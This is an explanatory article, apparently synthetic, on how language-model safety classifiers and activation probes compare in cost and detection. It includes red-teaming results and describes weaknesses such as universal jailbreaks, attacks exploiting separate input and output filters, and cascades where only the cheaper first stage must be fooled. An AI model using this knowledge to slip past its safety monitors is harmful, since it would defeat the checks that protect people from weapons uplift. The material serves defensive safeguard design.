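# Separate safety classifiers and probes on the main model: cost, detection quality and when each is preferred

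## The two designs and how their cost and detection are measured

A safety classifier is a program that screens conversations with a language model and flags dangerous ones, such as those asking for help with a chemical weapon. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google, which makes Gemini, both run such classifiers alongside the model that answers users (the main model). When a classifier flags a conversation, the developer's system can cut off the answer or pass the conversation to a check that uses more compute.

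Developers build these classifiers in two ways. A separate classifier is a second language model that reads the conversation from the start and judges whether it is harmful. A probe is a much smaller formula, often just a weighted sum, applied to numbers the main model has already computed while answering. The separate classifier noticeably raises the cost of every request, while the probe adds almost nothing. It is less clear how much detection quality, if any, a developer loses by choosing the probe. Company, academic and independent researchers ran a series of experiments on this question in 2025 and 2026.

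### Inside the main model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token enters the network as a vector (a list of numbers) and goes through a stack of layers. Every layer computes a new vector for each token from its current vector and those of the earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. One trip through the stack is called a forward pass. The model makes one forward pass over the prompt and then another for each token it writes.

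Each layer outputs a vector for each token. These vectors are called activations, or hidden states in many papers. Gemma 3 27B, an openly available model from Google, has 62 layers and vectors of 5,376 numbers, so it produces 333,312 numbers per token. Normally the model uses these numbers once and the serving software then discards them.

### Why refusal training needs a backup

Developers train their main models to refuse dangerous requests, and on plain requests this mostly works. It works much less well against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around the training. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested one of Anthropic's models on jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons that they had kept out of the classifiers' training data. Without classifiers the model refused 14% of the attempts. With them, the system refused more than 95%, for 23.7%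 more computation. (The 14% describes prompts that somebody designed to break the model, so it is no guide to how the model treats an ordinary dangerous question.)

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind also start from the premise, in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), that current training techniques do not make refusals robust enough, so developers need to monitor traffic as well.

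A developer could instead train the main model to do the safety classification itself, alongside its ordinary work. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, gives practical reasons against this. The extra training may harm the model's performance elsewhere, and it complicates an already complicated training process. It also makes patching slow, because the developer would have to retrain the main model, rather than just a separate classifier, when a new jailbreak appears.

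### Where each design sits in a request

A separate classifier runs its own forward pass over the text. It can process the prompt alone (an input classifier), the answer alone (an output classifier), or the answer together with its prompt (an exchange classifier). Sharma and colleagues combined an input classifier with an output classifier. Their output classifier scores the answer after every token, and the system stops the answer as soon as the score crosses a threshold, so the user may see only a harmless opening.

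A probe computes a score from the main model's activations for the current token during the forward pass, without processing the text itself. Its score is available at the same time as the token, which makes it slightly faster than a small separate classifier at checking the answer. The classifier can check the prompt in parallel with the main model, without delaying the first word of the answer, but according to Cunningham and colleagues it runs at least one forward pass behind on the answer itself.

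The two designs can compute their scores in the same way. The output classifier that Sharma and colleagues built is a language model with a "linear value head" on top, which is a weighted sum of activations, exactly like a simple probe. The designs differ in the network underneath. The developer tunes all the layers of a separate classifier to tell harmful text from harmless text, while a probe uses layers trained to write good answers, though these usually belong to a far larger model.

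### What a linear probe computes

Write $h$ for the activation vector of one token at one layer, with $d$ numbers in it. A linear probe has a weight for each of these numbers, collected in a vector $w$, and one constant $b$:

$$s = w \cdot h + b = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_dh_d + b$$

The function $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ maps the raw score $s$, called the logit, to a number between 0 and 1. The probe flags the token if that number exceeds a threshold $\tau$. In a toy model with $d = 3$, suppose the activations are $(2, -1, 0.5)$, the weights are $(1, 0.5, -2)$ and $b = -0.2$. The weighted sum is $2 - 0.5 - 1 = 0.5$. Adding $b$ gives a logit of 0.3, and $\sigma(0.3)$ is about 0.57, so the probe flags this token at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9.

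To train the probe, a developer collects prompts labeled harmful or harmless, runs them through the main model, stores the activations and fits $w$ and $b$ so that the scores match the labels. The main model's weights don't change. A probe can use a single layer, as Kramár and colleagues do with one from the middle of Gemini, or join the activations of all the layers into one long vector. The probe scores each token, so the developer also needs a rule for pooling the scores into a verdict on the whole text, and the choice of rule matters a good deal.

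Probes began as a research tool. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted them to the layers of image-recognition networks and compared them to thermometers, which measure something without influencing it.

### The cost per token

Researchers usually count cost in floating-point operations, where one multiplication or one addition is one operation. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give the standard estimate for the forward pass of a language model, per token:

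$$C_{\text{forward}} \approx 2N + 2Lnd$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters (the model's weights, excluding the embedding table that turns tokens into vectors), $L$ the number of layers, $d$ their width and $n$ the number of tokens in the context. The 2 in $2N$ counts two operations for each weight, multiplying it by an input and adding the product to a running total. Most people leave out the other term, which comes from attention, the step that brings information from earlier tokens into the current one.

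A probe on all layers has $Ld$ weights. By the same reasoning it costs $2Ld$ operations per token.

Anthropic's researchers published a worked example of this comparison, with Gemma 3 27B as the main model and Gemma 3 4B as the separate classifier. They used $L = 46$ and $d = 4096$ for the 27B model, which gives about 377,000 operations for the probe. They estimated the classifier's operations as twice its 4 billion parameters, or 8 billion.

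The layer count and the width are wrong. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) lists 62 layers and a width of 5,376, based on the model's open-source code. A copy of the configuration file on the model's Hugging Face download page has the same numbers. So the probe needs $2 \times 62 \times 5376 = 666{,}624$ operations, 77% more than the published figure.

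The 8 billion figure is also slightly off, but in the other direction. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 3,209 million parameters outside the 4B model's embedding table, 675 million inside it and a further 417 million in an image component. The estimate of Kaplan and colleagues excludes the embedding table, and a text classifier does not use the image component, which leaves about 6.4 billion operations.

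| Operations per token | As published | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B | 377,000 | 667,000 |
| Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier | 8 billion | 6.4 billion |
| Ratio | about 21,000 | about 9,600 |

Both corrections shrink the probe's compute advantage over the small classifier, together reducing it from a factor of 21,000 to 9,600. The probe's compute is still negligible, because Gemma 3 27B itself needs about 51 billion operations per token. The probe adds around 0.0013% to that, and the small classifier adds 12.5%.

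The gap also widens as models grow. In a standard network, $N$ is roughly $12Ld^2$, so a second model the same size as the main model needs about $12d$ times as much compute as an all-layer probe, and $d$ is larger in larger models. A second model of that size is at the high end of the range. Kramár and colleagues note that monitoring every interaction with a comparably capable model could double the cost of the service.

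Dropping the attention term understates the compute a separate classifier needs on long conversations. With $N \approx 12Ld^2$, the two terms are equal at $n = 12d$, which is a context of about 31,000 tokens for a model as wide as Gemma 3 4B ($d = 2{,}560$). Gemma 3 itself reaches that point at a longer context, because only about one in six of its layers attends to the whole text. The probe's compute per token doesn't depend on context length.

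Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and for these $N$ should count only the parameters in use. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 26 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion are active per token. Used as a separate classifier, it would need about 7.6 billion operations per token rather than 52 billion, but the operator would still need memory for all 26 billion parameters.

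Operation counts also leave out some of the monetary cost, such as the cost of moving data and, for an all-layer probe, of changing the serving software to output activations from every layer. These omitted costs would have to be enormous to overturn a ratio in the thousands, but a probe that is "almost free" in operations could still require a fair amount of engineering.

### Cascades and ensembles

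A developer does not have to choose one design for all the traffic. In a cascade, a cheap first classifier screens everything and passes selected cases to a more expensive one. The share that it passes on is the escalation rate, $f$, and the cost is

$$C_{\text{total}} = C_{\text{stage 1}} + f \cdot C_{\text{stage 2}}$$

If the first stage is the all-layer probe from above, the second is Gemma 3 4B and the escalation rate is 5%, the overhead is $0.0013\% + 0.05 \times 12.5\%$, or about 0.63% of the main model's computation. Gemma 3 1B, a smaller model of the same family, has 698 million parameters outside its embedding table and an overhead of 2.7%. Using it instead of the probe raises the total to about 3.4%, most of which comes from the first stage because it processes every input. With a probe as the first stage, that part of the overhead is negligible, and the developer can use nearly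 all the computation allotted to monitoring for the second stage.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate $f$ on harmless examples only, assuming that harmful requests are a negligible part of real traffic. That seems right for estimating cost. However, the second stage has to process the entire conversation it receives, so if long conversations are escalated more often, the share of tokens escalated (and of cost) will be higher than the share of requests.

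Cascades differ in how they choose what to send to the second stage. Cunningham and colleagues use a single threshold. Their system treats anything that scores below it as harmless and sends anything above it to the second stage. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. The probe decides when its score is very low or very high, and the language model decides the cases in between. In both cascades, a harmful request that scores low enough at the first stage never reaches the second, so an attacker may need to fool only the weaker classifier.

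An ensemble combines the scores of two classifiers into one decision, typically as a weighted average of their logits:

$$z = \alpha z_1 + (1 - \alpha) z_2$$

If a probe gives a harmful request a logit of −1 and a separate classifier gives it +3, their equally weighted average is +1, and a system with its threshold at 0 flags a request that the probe alone would have missed. Averaging helps only to the extent that the two classifiers make different mistakes. Running an ensemble on all traffic also takes the combined compute of its classifiers, so it is attractive to run one inside a cascade, on the escalated cases only.

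### Why the false positive rate matters so much

Nearly all requests to a chatbot are harmless, so a classifier that rarely flags harmless requests can still be wrong about most of the requests it flags. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It raises 95 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones, so more than 90% of the flagged requests are harmless.

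| False positive rate | False flags | Correct flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 95 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 95 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 95 | 49% |

Better detection does little to raise the share of flags that are correct. In the middle row, raising detection from 95% to 99% adds four correct flags and moves the share from 8.7% to 9.0%. The table also holds detection at 95% throughout, which is optimistic because a stricter threshold on a real classifier lets more harmful requests through.

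How much 1,000 false flags matter depends on what happens to a flagged request. If it is refused, 1,000 people don't get an answer they should have had. If a second classifier checks it, the developer pays for 1,000 extra classifier runs and the users never notice. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that a first stage can therefore tolerate a much higher false positive rate when it escalates requests rather than refusing them.

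An ordinary cascade can produce the figures in the example. Suppose the first stage forwards 98% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones to the second stage, which flags 97% of the harmful requests it receives and 2% of the harmless ones. The system then detects 95% of harmful requests ($0.98 \times 0.97$) with a false positive rate of 0.1% ($0.05 \times 0.02$). The first stage alone, at the same threshold, would have raised 50,000 false flags.

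### Measuring detection

The true positive rate is the share of harmful items that a classifier flags, and the false negative rate is the share it misses. The true positive rate is informative only alongside the false positive rate, because a classifier that flags everything has a true positive rate of 100%. Lowering the threshold for flagging raises both the true and false positive rates.

The simplest fair measure of detection is the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate. The tester sets the threshold so that the classifier flags, say, 0.1% of a harmless test set, then counts how much of the harmful set it catches. Attack success rate, the share of jailbreak attempts that still get harmful content past the classifier, is roughly one minus the true positive rate. Measuring at a single threshold is noisy because 0.1% of 2,000 harmless test items is only two items, so the threshold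 depends on the scores of two or three odd prompts.

One can use more of the data by plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. This plot is called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it is the AUROC. A perfect classifier has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5. The AUROC is also the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one.

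AUROC is a poor guide to deployment, though, because it weights all false positive rates from 0 to 100% equally, and nobody would run a classifier that refuses 30% of harmless requests. A classifier that catches nothing until its false positive rate reaches 0.1% and everything after that would have an AUROC of 0.999, but it would be useless in a deployment that requires a false positive rate below 0.1%.

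Cunningham and colleagues use log-space AUROC for this reason. They put the false positive rate on a logarithmic axis, keep only the range from 0.1% to 10%, and take the area under the curve there. Scaled so that a perfect classifier gets 1, the measure is

$$\frac{1}{2}\int_{-3}^{-1} \text{TPR}(10^{u})\, du$$

where $u$ is the base-10 logarithm of the false positive rate. The stretch from 0.1% to 1% now counts exactly as much as the stretch from 1% to 10%. In ordinary AUROC it counts a tenth as much.

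Ordinary and log-space AUROC can rank two classifiers differently. Suppose classifier A catches 80% of harmful items at every false positive rate from 0.1% to 10%. Classifier B catches 60% at rates from 0.1% to 1% and 95% at rates from 1% to 10%, and the two are identical outside this range. B's ordinary AUROC is higher by about 0.012, but A has the higher log-space AUROC, 0.80 to 0.775. A is clearly the better choice for a service that can tolerate only a few false flags per thousand requests.

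Log-space AUROC doesn't measure performance at false positive rates below 0.1%, which a service with millions of users may well want. It also depends on the test set, as do the rates used to calculate it. Some of the harmless prompts in Cunningham and colleagues' test set look dangerous, so they expect far more false positives there than on typical user traffic. The same problem is inherent in the cyber domain that Kramár and colleagues study, because a request from someone defending a network can look very much like one from an attacker. A false positive rate of 0.1% on one paper's harmless set is therefore not equivalent to 0.1% on another's, and the safest comparisons between a probe and a separate classifier are those that test both on the same data.

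## Separate classifiers: from two filters to a two-stage cascade

Llama Guard, which Inan and colleagues introduced in 2023, is an early example of a separate classifier. The paper's title calls it an "LLM-based input-output safeguard", meaning a large language model that checks both prompts and answers. Sharma and colleagues cite it as a predecessor of Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic presented in January 2025. They added a way to generate training data from written rules and a lot of adversarial testing.

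### From written rules to training data

The constitution in Constitutional Classifiers is a list of plain-language rules that sort content into harmful and harmless categories. In the chemical-weapons version, the harmful categories include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the harmless ones include explaining high-school chemistry. The harmless categories reduce false positives, because a classifier trained only on weapons questions and everyday chat could do well in training by flagging all chemistry.

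The training data comes from language models. A model without refusal training writes requests for every category in the constitution, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. A second model removes any accidental refusals. The developers then multiply the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. They also prompt another model to invent new attacks, and they add a pool of harmless conversations from contractors rather than users. When a new threat appears, they can edit the constitution and regenerate the data. Sharma and colleagues point out that the same data could also train a linear probe.

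They fine-tuned their classifiers, but a developer can also prompt a general-purpose model to act as one. They tested this alternative with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted in three ways: with instructions only, with step-by-step reasoning, and with 32 worked examples. Fine-tuned classifiers built from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku blocked more jailbreaks than any of these, caused fewer extra refusals and cost less to run.

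### The input and output classifiers

The input classifier receives the prompt inside a template that describes the task, and outputs its verdict as the next token. Its training data includes prompts that try to make the answer unintelligible without the prompt. The output classifier never receives the prompt, so the input classifier has to catch these cases.

The output classifier scores an unfinished answer, so at each token it has to estimate whether the full answer will turn out to be harmful. Write $z_t$ for its logit at token $t$. In training, its prediction at that token is

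$$p_t = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_t) + \omega \max_{\tau \le t} \sigma(z_\tau)$$

where $\omega$ is a weight that rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. When $\omega = 0$, every token's score counts by itself. When $\omega = 1$, the prediction is the highest score so far, so token scores of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3 become predictions of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7. This matches how the classifier works in deployment, where a stopped answer stays stopped even if later tokens would have looked harmless. Using the maximum from the start can make training unstable, because only the highest-scoring token then receives any correction. That is the reason for the gradual switch.

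At every token, the training loss compares $p_t$ with the label of the whole answer. A second term, the ordinary next-token prediction loss, acts as a regularizer.

### What the red-teamers found

A universal jailbreak is a prompting strategy that works on the vast majority of requests in a domain. Sharma and colleagues concentrate on these because a novice who wants to build a weapon needs many correct answers, not one. They illustrate the point with a simple model of a process with many steps. If someone needs ten detailed answers and gets each with a probability of 60%, they get all ten only 0.6% of the time. (The model treats the steps as independent, which is generous to the defense, since a method that works on one question often works on similar ones.)

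The researchers tested a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs bug-bounty programs. Both classifiers were fine-tuned versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was also the model they guarded. Of the 405 people invited, about 183 actively participated. The participants knew the system's architecture and could earn up to $15,000 for getting answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high on a rubric of technical details as an answer from a model without safeguards. The researchers estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

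None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions at that standard, although nine answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports. Many of the best-scoring reports relied on weaknesses in the grading rather than in the classifiers, for instance by eliciting very long answers that earned scattered points.

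One report at first appeared to be a universal jailbreak. The output classifier had worked, but a fault in the serving software let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after it flagged an answer, so harmful text still got through.

The prototype was robust, but it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which is too much for any consumer product. A system that blocks nearly half of its traffic is naturally hard to get past, so these results are rather little evidence of how robust a system with a tolerable refusal rate would be.

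A smaller analysis separates the contributions of the parts. The researchers replayed a random 10% sample of the red-teaming prompts against different configurations.

| Configuration | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | about 16% |
| Model with safety training | about 14% |
| The same, with an input classifier | 2% |
| The same, with input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

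Even the unprotected model "failed" on only 16% of the prompts, probably because participants had reworded the questions so much that the answers no longer contained the content the rubric was designed to detect. The bottom two rows are more informative. They show that the output classifier stopped three quarters of the attacks that got past the input classifier and the model's own training, so the second filter was worth having.

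### The 23.7% system

The usual figures for Constitutional Classifiers, 23.7% more computation and 0.38% more refusals, come from a later system. Sharma and colleagues built its classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which reduced the computation needed, and used them to guard a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They also wrote a much longer list of harmless categories, reset the thresholds and narrowed the subject to chemical weapons. The system refused more than 95% of 5,681 jailbreak attempts built with techniques that they had kept out of training.

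The false-positive test used 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai, so an increase of 0.38 percentage points amounts to 19 conversations. The increase was larger on chemistry questions, as one would expect. With the improved method applied to the prototype's wider constitution, the system refused about 1.74% of traffic, so some of the drop from 44% to 0.38% comes from using a narrower constitution.

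The researchers estimated the 23.7% figure by applying costs per input and output token to a sample of real queries, assuming an efficient implementation that reuses earlier computation where possible.

The thousands of hours of human red-teaming tested a different system from the one with the 23.7% overhead, which no human red-teamers attacked in the experiments. Anthropic has since acknowledged that a bug-bounty participant found one universal jailbreak against its first generation of classifiers.

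Sharma and colleagues also trained classifiers of five different sizes on the same data and found that larger ones caught more jailbreaks at a fixed false positive rate. Developers therefore have a reason to use a larger classifier, but the compute needed to run it on every token limits its size.

### Why two filters can miss what one reader would catch

A prompt and its answer can each look harmless even when the exchange as a whole is harmful. An answer such as "yes, but use twice as much" can't be judged without the question. A prompt can also have both an innocent and a dangerous reading, and only the answer shows which one the main model responded to.

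A two-filter system flags an exchange if the prompt scores above one threshold or the answer scores above another. Suppose that 1% of harmless prompts look like the prompt of some harmful exchange, that 1% of harmless answers look like its answer, and that the two are independent. Either filter can catch the harmful exchange only by also flagging 1% of harmless exchanges. A classifier that reads both the prompt and the answer can flag an exchange only when both match, which happens in 0.01% of harmless exchanges (1% of 1%). In the earlier example of a million requests, this reduces false flags from about 10,000 to about 100.

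More training data or larger classifiers would not fix this, because neither filter receives the evidence needed to tell the harmful exchange from the harmless ones.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei, Sharma and colleagues report that attackers exploited the gap. The jailbreaks also made the model noticeably less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, but only 49% under one jailbreak and 32.3% under another. The researchers find this only partly reassuring, because the difference between the two jailbreaks suggests that a better-designed attack could preserve more of the model's ability.

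### The exchange classifier

To fix this, they replaced both filters with a single exchange classifier. It first scores the prompt alone, as an input classifier would. Then, while the main model writes, it scores the answer in batches of tokens, with the prompt still in its context. It stores its computations for text it has already processed, so it doesn't start over with each batch.

The classifier needed no special training. Sharma and colleagues took their existing input classifier, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 3.5, and gave it the answers as well as the prompts. This raised the cost of the safeguard by 50%, because the two-filter system had used a smaller model for the answers.

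Red-teamers then attacked both systems, trying to get answers to eight target questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight, each scoring at least half as high on the rubric as an unguarded model's answer. Because the systems received different amounts of testing, the fair comparison is vulnerabilities per query. The two-filter system had 13 in 695,000 queries, or 0.0187 per thousand, and the exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000, or 0.0088 per thousand.

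So the rate fell by a factor of 2.1, but that figure rests on very few events. If the two systems were equally easy to break, and the 15 vulnerabilities fell at random over the 921,000 queries, the exchange classifier would have two or fewer of them about a quarter of the time. The comparison is also weaker because the two-filter system guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, while the exchange classifier guarded Claude Opus 4. The researchers doubt this matters much, since their earlier work suggested that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers.

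Other evidence also favors the exchange classifier. Four attacks on the two-filter system worked on all eight questions, and their inventors reported spending 27 hours on average to find them. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find. Refusals also fell, from 0.073% of production traffic with the two-filter design to 0.038% with the exchange classifier. The 0.073% is for Anthropic's newer implementation of the two-filter design, which uses different models and thresholds from the system that added 0.38%. Together with the structural argument, this evidence makes a good case that reading both halves of the exchange helps, though the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

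### A cascade of two language models

To bring the cost back down, Sharma and colleagues built a cascade in which both stages are exchange classifiers. The first stage is an internal Anthropic model with about a third of the size and cost of the second, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5. They set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal red-teaming data, so it escalates about 10% of traffic. The second stage has a much stricter threshold and, used alone, would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations.

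With the second stage's cost per exchange as the unit, the cascade formula gives

$$C_{\text{total}} = \tfrac{1}{3} + 0.1 \times 1 \approx 0.433$$

The first stage accounts for $0.333 / 0.433$, or 77%, of this total, which matches the reported share. Stricter escalation therefore can't save much more. Even if the first stage escalated nothing, the total would fall only to 0.333, a third of what running the second stage on everything would take.

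The researchers report that the new system costs 5.4 times less than the single exchange classifier. The cascade is responsible for only part of this. They also moved to newer models and made the serving software more efficient, and they say that the updated second-stage classifier alone would have cut the cost by a factor of 3. Taking the old two-filter system's cost as 100:

| System | Relative cost |
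|---|---|
| Two filters | 100 |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 |
| Updated second-stage classifier on all traffic (150 ÷ 3) | 50 |
| Two-stage cascade, as reported | 27.8 |
| Two-stage cascade, by the formula (50 × 0.433) | 21.7 |

The step from 50 to 27.8 is a factor of 1.8, while the formula predicts 2.3. Multiplying 2.3 by 3 would give a total reduction of 6.9 rather than 5.4. Sharma and colleagues don't explain the difference. Rounding could account for it, but only if several of the published figures (a third, 10%, a factor of 3) are off in the same direction. The escalated conversations could also be longer than average, but then the first stage's share would be below 77%. Either way, the cascade roughly halved the compute, and the newer models and software reduced it by more than that.

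As a rough estimate, 27.8% of the original 23.7% overhead would be about 6.6% of the main model's computation. The true figure depends on which model the classifiers guard, since the same classifier adds a smaller percentage to the computation of a larger model.

How much robustness did the saving cost? Not much, as far as anyone can tell.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Per thousand queries | Refusals in production |
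|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two filters | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0088 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |

The match between the bottom two rows is weak evidence because one more vulnerability in the exchange classifier would have raised its rate to 0.0133. The researchers had also changed the test before evaluating the cascade. They replaced four of the eight questions, showed participants sample questions with the grading rubrics, and raised the top reward to $35,000. These changes probably made the red-teamers more effective, which counts in the cascade's favor. Together, the two systems that read whole exchanges had 7 vulnerabilities in 795,000 queries, while the two-filter system had 13. A split at least this favorable to the exchange-reading systems would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

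No attack in the bounty program got answers to all the questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would give. However, expert red-teamers outside the program found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. The bounty results are therefore better for comparing systems than for judging what a determined expert could do. Anthropic has since replaced the cascade with a system whose first stage is a probe.

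### OpenAI's topic filter and reasoning monitor

OpenAI also uses two stages but divides the work differently. In April 2025, it added what it called a "safety-focused reasoning monitor" for biological and chemical threats to its o3 and o4-mini models (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI adds threat filter to its smartest models*). By the time of GPT-5, a quick classifier ran before the monitor and decided only whether a conversation was related to biology.

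According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), this arrangement now also covers cybersecurity and scans all conversations. The first tier checks whether a message concerns either subject. If it does, a specially trained model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's openly available safety classifier, uses reasoning to place the answer in a taxonomy of threats. It blocks the answer if the category is high-risk.

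Anthropic's first stage has to estimate whether an exchange is harmful, while OpenAI's only has to recognize its subject, which is easier. A small model can presumably do this with few misses. But a biology student's homework and a request for help with a pathogen are both about biology, so the more compute-intensive second tier has to process both. The escalation rate can't fall much below the share of traffic that concerns the two subjects, and for cybersecurity that share may be large on a service that many programmers use.

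With GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, OpenAI added probes, which are classifiers that run on the main model's activations, to a first tier that had used only separate models. In the version for GPT-6 Astra, the first tier combines these probes with an updated form of the older text-based topic classifier, and a message goes to the second tier if any of them flags it. This can only reduce the number of harmful messages that the first tier misses, but it also sends more messages to the second tier. For some higher-risk uses, the probes can also pause an answer while a separate check decides whether it is harmful. If the check finds nothing, the answer resumes.

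OpenAI's figures on how much its monitor catches are harder to interpret than Anthropic's. For ChatGPT agent, a 2025 product, OpenAI reported that the monitor caught 84% of one test set. For Astra, OpenAI says the reasoning monitor's performance is comparable to that for GPT-5.5 on a deliberately difficult mixture of borderline cases from real traffic, cases from its investigators and synthetic examples. Recall on such a mixture will be lower than on plainly harmful requests.

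SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested the whole safeguarded system from outside. GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of the harmless ones, up from 1%, so some of the gain may come from a stricter threshold. The test also counts refusals by the main model, and OpenAI had strengthened that model's training against jailbreaks in the meantime, so these numbers don't isolate the monitor's contribution.

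### What a separate model offers

Most of the practical advantages of a separate classifier come from its needing only the text of a conversation. The developer can patch it separately from the main model and keep it when the main model changes. OpenAI carried its topic classifier forward from GPT-5.5 and earlier releases with updates, but it has to train and tune its activation classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models. A developer who builds on another company's model and has no access to its activations can still use a separate classifier with it.

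Separate training may also make the safeguards fail on different inputs, so that an attack that gets past the main model's refusals is less likely to get past the classifier. OpenAI trains Astra's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate" the two.

A separate model can also work through a difficult case in writing before giving a verdict, which a weighted sum of activations cannot do. It is less clear how much this helps. In Sharma and colleagues' 2025 comparison, a fine-tuned Haiku that gave its verdict directly did better than a larger model prompted to reason step by step. Unlike that larger model, OpenAI's monitor is trained for this specific task, so the result is only weak evidence against it. Reasoning also takes more compute, since the model has to write many tokens for each verdict, so it is far more practical in a second stage than on all traffic.

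In the same 2025 paper, Sharma and colleagues mentioned linear probes as a simple alternative that uses the main model's internals. They were unsure at the time whether such methods could match the robustness of separate classifiers against universal jailbreaks.

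## Anthropic's 2025 experiment: probes and one retrained layer against smaller models

In a follow-up to Constitutional Classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues compared probes with separate classifiers of several sizes. They trained both on the same prompts and tested them on the same jailbreaks, so the results indicate how large a separate classifier must be to detect more than a probe does. They also tested an intermediate design, a copy of the main model's last layer retrained to classify prompts.

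The main model is the largest in a family of Claude 3 Sonnet models of different sizes. Four smaller members of the family, fine-tuned as separate classifiers, need about 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% of its computation. The 25% model has about the same overhead as Anthropic's Haiku-based classifiers at the time. The researchers also fine-tuned a full copy of the main model as a ceiling for comparison with the classifiers that need less computation.

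### Prompts only, about biological weapons

Every classifier in the study processes only the prompt, not the answer. Cunningham and colleagues chose this because a prompt classifier can share computation with the main model, which processes the same text, and because prompts contain the vast majority of the tokens that need checking. The choice leaves out jailbreaks that are visible only in the answer, or only when the prompt and answer are read together.

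The training data is an early version of the synthetic data for Constitutional Classifiers. It has about 70,000 prompts, half seeking information about building biological weapons and half harmless. The researchers disguised many of the prompts, for instance with ciphers or "pre-fills", in which the user supplies the opening words of the model's answer. They trained each language-model classifier for one pass through this data.

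About 4,000 of the harmful test prompts are dangerous biology questions under various disguises, only some of which also appear in the training data. The other 2,500 come from the human red-teaming of Constitutional Classifiers. The researchers kept only red-teaming prompts that had produced a harmful answer according to that system's output classifier.

This filter excludes attacks that fooled the output classifier, so the test set lacks some of the most successful attacks. The prompts in the set had presumably got past that system's input classifier, a separate language model with similar training data. If so, the red-team prompts are a harder test for separate classifiers than for probes.

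The harmless test prompts include OR-Bench, a collection of prompts that look harmful but aren't. The detection metric is log-space AUROC, which covers false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%.

### Why averaging over a long prompt fails

The probes in the study use the activations of a single layer. Write $h_t$ for the activation vector of token $t$ in a prompt of $T$ tokens. The mean probe averages these vectors and applies a linear probe to the result:

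$$\bar{h} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t, \qquad \text{score} = \sigma(w \cdot \bar{h} + b)$$

Averaging the activations means training takes little compute, because the researchers need only one vector per prompt, and every token still contributes to it. Since the mean probe is linear, its score equals the average of the logits it would give the individual tokens. A few harmful tokens in a long prompt therefore barely change the score.

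Suppose a probe gives every harmless token a logit of −4 and every harmful token a logit of +4. A prompt of 1,000 tokens contains five harmful ones in a row. Its average logit is

$$\frac{995 \times (-4) + 5 \times 4}{1000} = -3.96$$

and its score is $\sigma(-3.96)$, or 0.019. A prompt with no harmful tokens at all scores $\sigma(-4)$, or 0.018. Real harmless prompts differ from one another by far more than 0.001, so no threshold could separate the two.

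The moving-average probe (the researchers call it the EMA probe, for exponential moving average) uses the same weights as the mean probe but applies them to each token separately. It then updates a running average after every token and takes the highest value that the average reaches:

$$s_t = \sigma(w \cdot h_t + b), \qquad \text{EMA}_t = \alpha s_t + (1-\alpha)\,\text{EMA}_{t-1}, \qquad \text{score} = \max_t \text{EMA}_t$$

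The average starts at zero, and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the value that worked best in preliminary experiments. The current token then has half the weight, the token before it a quarter, and so on. The last four tokens together have 94% of the weight, so the probe responds to what is happening within a phrase. In the example, harmless tokens have a score of 0.018 and harmful ones a score of 0.982:

| Token | Score | Moving average |
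|---|---|---|
| Last harmless token before the passage | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Harmful token 1 | 0.982 | 0.500 |
| Harmful token 2 | 0.982 | 0.741 |
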